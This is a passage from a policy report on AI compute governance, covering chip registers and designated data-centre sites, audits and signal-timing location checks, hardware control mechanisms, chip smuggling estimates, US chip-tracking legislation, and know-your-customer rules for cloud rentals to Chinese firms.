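Scher and colleagues consider data centres with 100,000 chips easy to find and those with 10,000 probably fairly easy. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and think finding those with fewer than 100 "may start to become quite difficult". They expect their limit of 16 chips to be challenging, and chose it partly because a lower one would be even less feasible. The table shows their timetable for registering clusters of each size, and the methods they rate very useful to a government searching its own territory.

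| H100-equivalents in cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Registered by | Most useful methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | Reporting, sales records, inspections, satellites, interviews |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | Reporting, sales records, inspections, satellites, interviews |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Reporting, sales records, inspections, interviews |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Reporting, inspections, interviews, compensation, undercover sales, black-market monitoring |
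| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Reporting, compensation, undercover sales, black-market monitoring |

These ratings are judgements, since no government has tried such an inventory. They seem plausible, but they suggest that finding small holdings of chips depends heavily on owners' cooperation. Satellites don't help there, and sales records and inspections become less reliable. Governments would mostly have to ask owners to come forward, pay them to do so, and try to catch those who trade illegally. Epoch AI's researchers, working as outsiders without legal powers, had located roughly half the world's AI computing after more than a year. A government with subpoenas and sales ledgers should do much better, at least on its own territory.

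### Moving the chips and keeping the register

Under the draft treaty, each government would have 120 days to find its covered clusters and bring them into declared facilities. By the same deadline it would submit a register listing the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. It would update the register at least every 90 days.

Many chips would not have to move. Scher and colleagues would turn existing data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents into monitored facilities if inspectors could secure them. Clusters below 1,000 would have to move to a larger site. They don't give a general rule for clusters between those sizes. Inspectors should be able to reach every site quickly, perhaps within 12 hours of an airport with international flights, and could demand further consolidation if there were too many sites to monitor.

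The deadlines in the table roughly match the time each cluster would need for a banned training run. A cluster of 1,000, for example, could finish one in 12 days and would be on the register by day 10. Registering the largest clusters first is sensible, because they are the most urgent and the easiest to find. Scher and colleagues fitted a curve to data on AI supercomputers and concluded that governments could register most chips quickly, even though most clusters would take much longer. But the timetable allows two years for clusters of 16 to 100, while the treaty's own text allows 120 days for everything. The longer period looks more realistic, but it would also give owners more time to hide chips, a risk that Scher and colleagues acknowledge.

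Finding space at the host sites may be harder than finding the chips. Moving 150,000 H100s would require about 190 megawatts at the new sites before cooling, as much as a very large data centre uses. Even the fastest builders take well over 120 days to build one that size. Existing data centres could take some of the chips, but only if they had spare power and the right equipment, such as liquid cooling for some of the newest servers. Governments would have to prepare host sites before the rule took effect. Otherwise many chips would sit switched off in storage, which would satisfy inspectors but leave owners unable to use them.

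Once the chips were in place, anyone wanting to move them would need approval, and the government would have to give at least 14 days' notice so that inspectors could watch. Broken chips would count as working ones until inspectors had certified their destruction. Without this rule, an owner could declare chips broken, drop them from the register and repair them later. The notice period matters because a register updated every 90 days is too slow on its own. Someone could remove a thousand H100s from a site the day after an update, complete a banned run in 12 days and return the chips long before the next update. Inspectors would also need evidence between updates that the chips had stayed on site.

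Scher and colleagues don't think using chips remotely would be too great a burden for their owners, since cloud customers already work that way, although a hospital or laboratory that keeps its data on the premises might disagree. They suggest that the US government could rely on its power to take private property for public purposes, for which the Fifth Amendment requires compensation. If owners kept legal ownership of their chips but the chips were moved to somebody else's building, courts might have to decide how much the owners had lost. Buying all 150,000 chips in the example would cost about $4.7 billion at 2025 prices, about an eighth of the $38 billion that Epoch AI estimates it costs to build a data centre with one gigawatt of computing equipment.

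A government that isn't ready to force owners to move their chips could offer them incentives instead. Scher and colleagues propose buying chips from owners who want to sell, and offering cheap electricity to those who would rather keep their chips and house them in a monitored facility. Universities and small firms might well accept, since power and cooling are expensive. A public computing centre could host a department's servers, give its researchers remote access and record the serial numbers. Combined with Barnett's proposed limits on sales to small buyers, these incentives would reduce the number of scattered clusters without a fight over property rights.

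Incentives would attract the owners with the least to hide. Scher and colleagues conclude that voluntary schemes can't give rival states the assurance they need, because some owners would refuse and neither government would believe that the other had handed over all its chips. Incentives would still help a domestic regulator, because inspectors wouldn't have to find the university clusters that moved voluntarily and could spend the time on owners who turned down incentives such as cheap electricity.

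## Keeping chips in place, and controls built into the chips

Inspectors can check that registered chips have stayed on site by counting them during visits, or by sealing equipment so that removing it leaves a trace. Between visits, the chips can send inspectors evidence of their location.

### Counts and seals

In a physical audit, inspectors go to the site and look for the chips on the register, but they need to check only a random sample. Suppose someone has removed 1,000 of the 100,000 chips registered at a site. An inspector who looks for 300 of them at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing, since the chance that all 300 are still there is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Smaller thefts require much larger samples. To have the same chance of detecting the theft of 100 chips, the inspector would have to look for about 3,000, and for 16 chips, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, about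 17,000.

Ansari (2026) surveys 20 ways to monitor or control AI chips in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and rates inspections as ready to use today, but notes that they take a lot of labour and can't be continuous. An operator who knows the date of an audit can bring missing chips back for it. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, raises this problem with a US bill that would accept "periodic" audits, and points out that nuclear inspectors avoid it by coming at random or at short notice. Surprise visits would still have to be frequent, because with four random visits a year there would be only about a one in eight chance that one fell within the 12 days that 1,000 H100s need for a run banned by the draft treaty.

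Seals are cheap and work without power or a network connection. An inspector fixes a numbered tag to a rack door and checks on the next visit that it is intact. Seals work better for chips in storage or transit than for chips in use, because technicians in a large cluster are always replacing failed parts and would have to keep breaking the seals.

### Timing a signal

Satellite positioning might seem the obvious way to locate chips between visits. But the signals often don't reach the inside of a data centre, and IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, puts the cost of faking them at as little as $200. The study favours timing messages instead, because no message can travel faster than light. The check works like this:

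1. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature against the register, which shows which chip replied.
4. The enforcer works out the greatest distance the messages could have covered in that time.

maximum distance = round-trip time × signal speed ÷ 2

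Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 0.01 × 200,000 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km from the server.

The chip's true distance is usually shorter than the maximum calculated from its reply time, because cables seldom run straight and the chip takes time to sign its reply. Its owner can make it look even farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make a chip 2,000 km away look as if it is in the next room.

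Suppose a company reports that its chips are in Johor, Malaysia, and a trusted server across the strait in Singapore checks this. If the chips reply to the server within 5 milliseconds over fibre, they are at most 500 km away. They can't be in China, because even the southern island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore. A radio link can be faster than fibre, so a cautious enforcer would use the speed of light in air, about 300,000 km per second. That raises the limit to 750 km, which still rules out China. IAPS warns that private fibre lines, which avoid the internet's congestion and detours, could make a distant chip seem closer than it is. This would mislead an enforcer only if they converted delays into distances using typical internet speeds instead of the speed of light.

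Timing is far too coarse to identify a building. Moving a chip 100 metres changes the round trip by only a microsecond, while an unexplained delay of one millisecond is equivalent to 100 km. Enforcers can narrow the area by using servers in several directions, but the published estimates of accuracy remain modest:

- IAPS gives a range of about 10 to 1,000 km, depending on the method.
- Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* gives a median of about 60 miles (97 km).
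- Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology gives about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

An error of 60 miles doesn't matter much when the question is whether a chip is in Malaysia or China. It matters more in Taiwan, which is only about 80 miles from the mainland at the nearest point, and a great deal if the rule names buildings. If someone moved chips from a designated data centre in northern Virginia to a warehouse ten miles away, the chips' replies would take perhaps 0.16 milliseconds longer. IAPS suggests looking for lasting changes in a chip's usual delay, which might catch such a move, though changes to the network would also cause false alarms.

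An enforcer could instead put a trusted server inside each designated site and accept only very fast replies from the chips. The chips would have to sign their replies in a very predictable time. Inspectors would also have to make sure that nobody moved the server along with the chips, and if they are doing that, they could just count the chips instead.

The method also depends on the keys staying secret. If someone could copy a chip's key to another machine at the approved site, that machine could answer while the chip worked elsewhere. The enforcer also has to know which key belongs to which chip, control the servers, and know where those servers are. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, a security director at the chip firm Rambus says that authenticated connections can solve the problem of false replies, which is true as long as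 the keys stay secret.

Some chips won't respond. A chip may be broken, switched off or in a smuggler's warehouse. It may also be in a data centre that its owner keeps off the internet for security, in which case inspectors would have to visit. A missing response is therefore a reason to investigate, but not proof of a violation.

Cost is not a serious obstacle. IAPS estimates that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, about the price of 32 H100s in 2025. Ansari reports that it would need several dozen servers, while AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* puts the number needed for good accuracy worldwide at under 500.

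### How many chips reach China

The record of US export controls gives some idea of how many chips are diverted when nobody reliably checks on them after the sale. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because they had to rely on press reports and other indirect evidence. Scher and colleagues' estimate is of similar size, at 100,000 to a million H100s in total.

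The median estimate is roughly 1% of the 15 million H100-equivalents delivered worldwide by November 2025. That would be a respectable result for a policy meant to slow China down, but a poor one for enforcing a ceiling of 10²⁶ operations, because 50,000 H100s working together could exceed it in a month. A location requirement with regular inspections might lose far fewer chips, but there is no evidence yet that it would.

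Prosecutors have dealt with only a small part of the trade. In December 2025 the US Justice Department said it had broken up a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. At 2025 prices that is about 5,000 chips, less than 4% of the median estimate for 2024 alone.

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", although traders at a market in Shenzhen were openly selling H100s. But in December 2026 he acknowledged at a Senate hearing that smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

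Checks on exported chips can't catch every kind of diversion. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* relays an allegation that Huawei used front companies to obtain more than two million chips directly from TSMC, over ten times the median smuggling estimate for 2024. Nvidia's tracking software could not have revealed this, because Nvidia never handled the chips. Someone would have had to check who was really placing the orders with TSMC.

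### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make exporters track advanced AI chips. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, which Rehman quotes, would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on chips that go abroad. Commerce could choose among several methods. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), an earlier draft, lists site audits, timed signals from trusted servers, and certificates from US-headquartered companies that keep the chips under their own secure control. The certificates would presumably let Amazon or Microsoft vouch for their own data centres abroad, much as the Diffusion Framework relied on reports from approved companies.

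The bill is now close to becoming law. Faisal reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last committee chair whose approval it needed, agreed on 3 December 2026 to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. The text published on 8 December would require businesses to track their chips (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*), and the House could vote on it within days.

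Senator Elizabeth Warren summed up the bill's aim as "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". Tagging would help enforce limits by country. But the bill would not apply to a chip that moves from Ohio to Indiana, and a timed signal would seldom reveal a move between neighbouring buildings abroad. A government would need a further law and probably more inspectors to confine chips to designated sites.

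The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia representatives privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this." Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment on his account. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) takes the account from MIT Technology Review.

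Nvidia's own software suggests that Foster is right. In December 2025 Nvidia announced an optional service for monitoring fleets of GPUs, and stressed that the GPUs had no "hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors". The service estimates a GPU's location from signal delays, about as accurately as an internet address would, according to PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*. The finished product, Fleet Intelligence, also checks that the hardware and its software are genuine. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the product for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the US. Customers could use it to prove the identity and location of their chips in audits by BIS.

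Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 GPUs so far. Even if these were all B200s, they would have less than a sixth of the computing power at SpaceXAI's Colossus 2. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia has not set a date for the new requirement or explained what will happen to a neocloud that refuses. Nvidia also limits the signed reports to its two newest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, which leaves out the H100s that smugglers have been selling for years. This may be a product choice rather than a hardware limit. Intel's *GPU Attestation*, a technical guide, lists the H100 among the chips whose signed reports Intel can check, and the Foundation for American Innovation reports that a small team has already located an H100 by timing its replies.

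### Controls on use, wherever the chip is

If chips could report or limit what they were doing, their location would matter less. A university could keep its servers in the basement, and the enforcer would rely on controls in the chips instead of controls at a data centre. Policy researchers call such functions hardware-enabled mechanisms. Location verification is the simplest, and the more ambitious ones would count a chip's operations or stop it from running without permission.

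H100s already have debugging counters for operations, memory use and traffic between chips, but Ansari considers them the weakest basis for enforcement because people can access them through the firmware. A stronger design would seal the AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. Another would spread thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each controlling an essential circuit. Each block would have an allowance that runs down as the chip works, and the chip would fail if no new signed licence arrived in time. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need fewer than 400 million, or about 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

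It is hard to decide how large the allowance should be. Suppose a regulator wanted to stop anyone with fewer than 10,000 H100s from performing 10²⁴ operations in a month. Each chip's monthly allowance would have to be 10²⁰ operations, which it would use up in about 28 hours at half its peak speed. A company that only ran finished models would exhaust its allowance by the second day of the month. The regulator could give such companies more, but would then need some way other than the counter to check that they were really running finished models.

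Limits on communication between chips would burden these companies less. One proposal would let chips exchange data at full speed within an approved group but at less than one gigabyte per second outside it. Small groups of chips could be used for anything, while large training runs would slow down. Ansari warns that better methods of training over slow connections are making such limits less useful.

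The table gives Ansari's ratings of the main options in April 2026.

| Mechanism | What it would do | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Confirm that chips are on site | Usable now |
| Chip registry | Record each chip from factory to destruction | Near-term |
| Location verification | Show roughly where a chip is | Near-term in software; tamper-resistant hardware needs research |
| Operation counter | Measure how much computing a chip has done | Needs research |
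| Off-switch with licences | Stop a chip whose licence has run out | Needs research |
| Limits on links between chips | Slow down training on large clusters | Speculative |
| Joint approval of training runs | Let several governments authorise each large run | Speculative |

These ratings come from published studies, and Ansari took the more cautious view where the studies disagreed. The rating for location software looks a little pessimistic because Nvidia is already selling some. The others seem reasonable. The mechanisms that could replace designated sites still need research, while those that are ready mostly help inspectors keep track of chips at known sites.

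### Could they make designated sites unnecessary?

Scher and colleagues concede that mechanisms of this kind could eventually make it unnecessary to centralise chips. A government with good mechanisms could spare owners much of the cost and disruption of moving their chips. This weakens the case for a permanent location requirement, but not the case for one in the next few years.

Such mechanisms would probably take years to become widespread. Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues (2024) that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. On that estimate, if the companies began at the end of 2026, the mechanisms would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

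Much of the delay comes from chips that are already in use. If the world's stock keeps doubling every nine months, today's chips will make up only about 2.5% of it in four years, but they amount to around 44 million H100-equivalents. A counter built into next year's chips would not stop people from using them. A government could try to add some functions to old chips through software updates, as advocates of location verification suggest, but the owners it most wanted to watch would be the least likely to install them. Designated sites can house both old and new chips. A government might therefore sensibly start by requiring designated sites and later exempt chips with mechanisms it trusts.

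Even then, inspectors would need to know where many of the chips are. Ansari argues that nobody should expect a chip to withstand every attack by a state with a good laboratory, and that the realistic standard is hardware that shows signs of tampering. Inspectors would have to check for those signs. They could do so wherever the chips were, but a few hundred guarded data centres are easier to visit than tens of thousands of basements, and guards and cameras give an attacker less time alone with the hardware. Good mechanisms could allow fewer inspections and more sites, but they probably couldn't replace a register.

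Controls built into chips would have to be in every manufacturer's chips. If Nvidia added an off-switch and Huawei didn't, buyers who didn't want one would have a reason to choose Huawei. A location requirement avoids this problem because inspectors can count any manufacturer's chips.

### Security flaws and remote shutdown

Nvidia has campaigned against controls in its chips under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." It has a commercial interest in opposing them, but the security argument deserves to be taken seriously. Intel's SGX, a feature meant to protect sensitive computations even from a computer's owner, has had a series of serious flaws, which Ansari treats as a warning. A flaw in a counter would let somebody train a forbidden model, and a flaw in an off-switch could let a criminal or a foreign government disable thousands of chips at once, including those that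 hospitals and banks rely on. Some designs also build the encryption method permanently into the hardware, so if somebody broke it, owners would have to replace the chips.

Location verification carries much less of this risk, since the chip only has to reply to a signal. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that supports the Chip Security Act, argues that timed signals would not create a backdoor and that a software update could add them. This seems right, though any software that communicates with the outside world needs its own protection. The Center overstates the Act when it says that it "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The text it quotes only prevents the Act from being read as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Nvidia could still add a kill switch voluntarily, and Congress could require one in a later law.

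Without an off-switch, location verification can only alert officials that a chip may have been moved. If a chip registered in Malaysia stops reporting its location and turns up in Shenzhen, US officials can't disable or retrieve it. They can find out who bought it, stop selling to that company and perhaps prosecute somebody. That may deter resellers who want to stay in business, but not a front company set up for a single purchase.

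An off-switch would be more effective, but few governments would want another country to have one for their data centres. Ansari considers remote shutdown a research problem technically and speculative politically, because whoever controlled it would have power over every country that used the chips. Relations over chips are already bad. Beijing denounced the plan to add the Chip Security Act and its companion bills to the defence bill, calling it a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

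Some researchers would share the power by requiring several governments to approve each licence. But if approval had to be unanimous, any one of them could shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign, and if a majority were enough, a group of allies could shut out a rival. Nobody has worked out who would sign, or what would happen if a signatory failed to respond. This problem is milder with designated sites. Foreign inspectors might want to watch, but the host government would control the doors and the power supply, and no other country could turn off its chips remotely.

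## Knowing who uses the chips

A company barred from buying a chip can still use it remotely while the chip stays in its designated data centre. If a firm in Beijing rents chips in Johor, inspectors can confirm that the chips are in Malaysia by counting them and timing their signals, but these checks won't show who is renting them. Enforcing a ban on certain customers therefore requires checking the provider's customer accounts as well as its buildings.

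### Renting what a company may not buy

Until November 2026, US law mostly allowed such rentals. BIS advised in 2009 that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). By late 2025, the Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance were using such rentals to train their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres, according to The Irish Times' *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025).

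Journalists have found three deals large enough to give an idea of the scale. The last column assumes that each chip equals 2.25 H100s.

| Customer | Provider or location | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up | Indonesian data centre | 2,300 Blackwells | 5,000 |
| Tencent | Japanese cloud provider | 15,000 B200s | 34,000 |
| ByteDance | Aolani, in Malaysia | 36,000 B200s | 81,000 |

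The first two come from Tan (2026), *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, and the third from TechRepublic's *ByteDance's $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls*. Together they amount to about 120,000 H100-equivalents, not far below the median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024. But nobody had to smuggle these chips, and Nvidia confirmed that it had no objection to the ByteDance deal, which it said was consistent with the export controls of the time.

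At 40% of peak speed, ByteDance's cluster could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 18 days. INF Tech's cluster is much smaller, with 2,300 chips, which Tan points out is enough to fine-tune a frontier model but far too few to train a new one. But in about 11 days those chips could perform the 4 × 10²⁴ operations that DeepSeek-R1 required, so the cluster's small size is only partly reassuring.

The total amount of chip rental is unknown because providers don't publish customer lists. Tan reports that at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities have sought restricted US technology through cloud services in third countries. Chinese customers also hold five- to seven-year reservations on much of the computing capacity now under construction in Southeast Asia.

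### Know-your-customer checks

Banks have to establish who their customers are before handling their money, a duty called "know your customer" or KYC. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed a similar duty for companies that rent out large amounts of AI computing. US cloud providers did not then have to verify who was renting their chips. Under the proposal, a provider would do the following:

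1. **Identify the company.** It would collect the customer's name, proof of incorporation, registered address, directors and tax number, and check them against government registries.
2. **Find the beneficial owners.** These are the people who ultimately own or control the company. The provider would record their names, nationalities, home addresses and identification numbers.
3. **Ask what the computing is for.** The customer would describe its project in general terms and disclose anyone to whom it sublets the chips.
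4. **Measure the volume of use.** The provider would keep a running total and look for changes that don't fit the stated project.
5. **Keep records.** These would cover customers it turned away as well as those it accepted.
6. **Report high-risk customers.** The government would define the warning signs, such as unexplained funding or an order much larger than today's leading models need.
7. **Refuse or end access.** The provider would turn away customers that the rules exclude, and cut off existing ones if the government ordered it to.

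Providers already have most of what they need for the fourth step, because they bill by the chip-hour. An H100 can perform at most 7.1 × 10¹⁸ 8-bit operations in an hour, so 10²⁶ operations take at least 14 million chip-hours. A customer with 10,000 H100s could reach that total in 58 days. Heim and Egan's comment to BIS, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (2023), suggested warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold, which this customer would trigger on days 29 and 47. The provider would have to end the customer's access at the threshold if it hadn't verified them by then.

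How soon a customer counts as reaching the threshold depends heavily on how the provider converts chip-hours into operations. When the same two researchers estimated the cost of a run of 10²⁶ operations, they assumed 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of peak speed. At that rate, the run takes about 70 million chip-hours, and the customer with 10,000 H100s would need more than nine months to reach the threshold. A bill doesn't show which arithmetic the customer used or how efficiently the chips ran, so a regulator would have to choose one conversion for everyone. Assuming peak speed is safer, but it brings in more customers who are nowhere near the threshold.

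Large customers are quite easy to identify. In 2023 anyone who wanted more than 512 AI chips usually had to negotiate with the provider, and a run of 10²⁶ operations would have cost at least $350 million. Nobody spends that much anonymously, but the customer who signs the contract may not be the final user.

### Resellers, subsidiaries and split orders

A cloud provider's customer may rent the chips to someone else. Aolani reportedly owned about $100 million of hardware before its roughly $2.5 billion deal with ByteDance. An order that large from a company that small is an obvious reason to ask who will use the chips, and in this case Nvidia knew it would be ByteDance. In a longer chain of resellers, each company may know only its direct customer. Egan and Heim propose that providers investigate subletting where relevant, and the revoked 2023 executive order told the Commerce Department to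 make foreign resellers of US cloud services identify their customers.

Checking only a customer's address can miss its parent company, because a company registered in Singapore may belong to one in Shanghai. The US definition of a beneficial owner covers anyone who holds at least 25% of a company or has substantial control over it. If five investors hold 20% each, none meets the 25% threshold, and the provider has to judge who has substantial control. The provider can't do that from a share register alone, and some owners will use shell companies to make it harder.

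Customers can also split their use among providers. US banks have to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so some people break up their deposits to avoid a report, which is now a crime called structuring. A customer who divided 10²⁶ operations equally among three compute providers would use a third of the threshold at each, and none of them would issue even the first warning. Slow connections between providers make it harder to train a single model this way, but a company can easily divide up separate experiments or inference.

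Providers could catch some of this by comparing their customer lists. A technique called private set intersection lets two companies find the names on both lists without revealing the rest. US antitrust law may restrict such sharing between competitors, so Egan and Heim want official guidance or legislation to permit it. The comparison would miss a customer who used a different company name with each provider, unless the providers also compared beneficial owners.

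Heim and Egan also propose that the Commerce Department collect figures every six months on how much computing US providers rent to each region, including to customers below the threshold. These figures could reveal a suspicious trend, such as a surge in small Chinese orders, but collecting them twice a year is far too slow to stop a training run that takes 18 days.

Someone has to make sure cloud providers do the checks, because they earn money from the customers they are supposed to turn away. US regulators did not enforce the reporting rules for banks between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, reports rose sharply, and customers became more evasive. A cloud provider with a billion-dollar tenant has a much stronger motive than a bank clerk to avoid asking questions. A location requirement would help because the regulator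 would have a list of operators to audit and could threaten to withdraw a site's designation.

None of these checks apply when a developer runs its own chips, as Google does. Egan and Heim suggest that such companies might keep similar records of their internal use, but a regulator would then be relying on developers to report on themselves.

### The November 2026 rule

BIS now uses its control over chip exports to impose something close to a know-your-customer duty on foreign data centres. Under its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the centre will provide "significant" computing to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. BIS will decide on applications case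 by case. Exporters and data centres must investigate their customers, including any indirect ownership from those places.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure that BIS used in the Diffusion Framework. This is about 750 H100s or 330 B200s, so all three deals in the table above would be well over the limit. Chips in separate data centres count together if the centres are linked to work as a unified whole, which makes it harder to evade the rule by spreading one large job across several buildings. But a customer just under the limit, running 750 H100s at 40% of peak speed, could still perform almost 2 × 10²⁵ operations in a year, more than four times the number used to train DeepSeek-R1.

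The licence requirement also applies if a data centre changes its customers after receiving the chips. According to Morrison Foerster, it applies whether or not the company that now holds the chips took part in the original sale. Without this rule, a Malaysian operator could import chips for local customers and rent them to ByteDance a month later.

BIS made an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for shoppers or videos for social media users. This could matter a great deal to ByteDance, which owns TikTok. But with the exception, the rule depends not only on who the customer is but also on what the customer is doing, which is much harder to check.

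The rule's other main part requires a licence for chips going to Malaysia and four other countries. American-owned companies are exempt if they submit reports, which *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes as monthly. The exemption does not cover the controls on remote access, so an American cloud provider in Johor would still need a licence for chips it meant to rent to ByteDance on a large scale.

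Accounts of the rule give different dates. BIS's announcement is dated 15 November 2026, and BIS filed the text for public inspection on 16 November. The rule took effect on 19 November, when the Federal Register published it. Comments are open until 19 January 2027. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that companies with pending or ongoing chip sales have 90 days to obtain licences. But the rule's text gives the 90 days to data centres that were already providing significant computing to the restricted companies. These data centres need a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue.

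Data centres that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". This is a serious threat to an operator that wants Nvidia's next generation of chips, but less so to one that already has all the chips it needs. BIS also says it may penalise countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting imports from them. It will probably need those countries' help, because American officials need permission to enter a data centre in Johor, while Malaysian officials can enter whenever Malaysian law allows.

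### Rental inside the United States

Like other US export controls, the November rule does not apply to chips that have never left the United States. *China's Nvidia Loophole*, by Gardizy, reports that ByteDance has rented Nvidia's best chips from Oracle for use there, and that the state-owned China Telecom has sought a similar deal. BIS has few powers over such rentals, or over sales to the American subsidiaries of foreign companies.

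Tan thinks Chinese companies have probably preferred to rent in third countries because the US government can collect intelligence more easily at home. Writing six months before the rule, Tan warned that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage these companies to rent in the United States instead. This could now happen, because ByteDance's supplier may need a licence for a thousand chips in Malaysia, while Oracle could offer the same number in Texas without one.

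The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS close this gap by giving it the power to regulate, license and punish remote access. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026). The House text, reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *Remote Access Security Act*, defines remote access as access by a foreign person, over a network, to an item located elsewhere. It includes access on a "reckless, or negligent basis", so a provider presumably couldn't escape liability by never asking who its customers were. The Act's reach over a Chinese company's American subsidiary might depend on whether BIS could treat the subsidiary as a foreign person.

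Even if the Act passed, BIS would have to write the regulations, and could use the power only where access might pose "a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy, as Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* explains. The bill was still with the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act*. An earlier version passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate, and this one will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in January 2027.

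### Selling compared with renting

Supporters of KYC checks argue that governments can control rented chips more precisely than sold ones. The table summarises Heim and Egan's comparison.

| What a government may want to control | Chips sold abroad | Chips rented out |
|---|---|---|
| Country | First destination only | Provider can refuse customers by country if it checks who they are |
| User | First buyer only | Provider can keep checking throughout the rental |
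| Use | Nothing after the sale | Provider sees the volume of computing |
| Later changes of policy | No effect on chips already sold | Provider can limit or end access |

The US could order an American cloud provider to close a dangerous customer's account the same day. In 2023, Heim and Egan therefore advised against a general ban on Chinese customers. They wanted to exclude only organisations on the Entity List, which names foreign entities subject to special US trade restrictions, and to tighten the rules once there was evidence of serious danger. BIS has since gone further by requiring licences for large rentals to any Chinese company.

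But the comparison slightly overstates the advantage of renting. Ending a rental stops only future computing, and a customer who has finished training a model can download the parameters and leave. Heim and Egan's approach therefore works only if the government notices the danger before the training run ends. During the 90 days that BIS gave existing providers, a cluster like ByteDance's could perform about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Contracts of five to seven years also make it expensive to end access, and a foreign provider may refuse to do so.

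Letting rivals keep renting chips also has strategic benefits. Tan notes that US intelligence agencies may be able to learn about Chinese AI from American cloud providers, and that the threat of cutting off access is useful in negotiations but works only once. These are good arguments for renting out chips instead of selling them, but they apply mainly to providers the US can give orders to.

### Privacy, cost and customers who leave

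KYC checks need not involve reading anyone's code or data. Egan and Heim rely on billing records, the type of cluster and the customer's own description of the project. The checks on people are more intrusive, as providers would hold the home addresses and identity numbers of owners. The proposed warning signs include a director's current affiliation with a research institution in a "country of concern", so a harmless medical start-up could come under suspicion because one of its directors also teaches in Shanghai. If a report to the government led to a refusal, the start-up would need a way to appeal, but the proposal does not describe one.

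Banks' experience suggests that costs could be high. Financial companies in the United States and Canada spent an estimated $56.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022. Heim and Egan expect far lower costs for computing, because banks have to check every customer while very few companies would reach 10²⁶ operations. Their argument is convincing at that threshold, but less so at the one BIS has chosen. The hardware for 750 H100s cost about $23 million in 2025, which many companies that will never train a frontier model could afford. A provider would also have to investigate a customer's ownership to know that the rule doesn't apply. BIS would have to supervise all this, and Tan reports that it already struggles to police exports of hardware.

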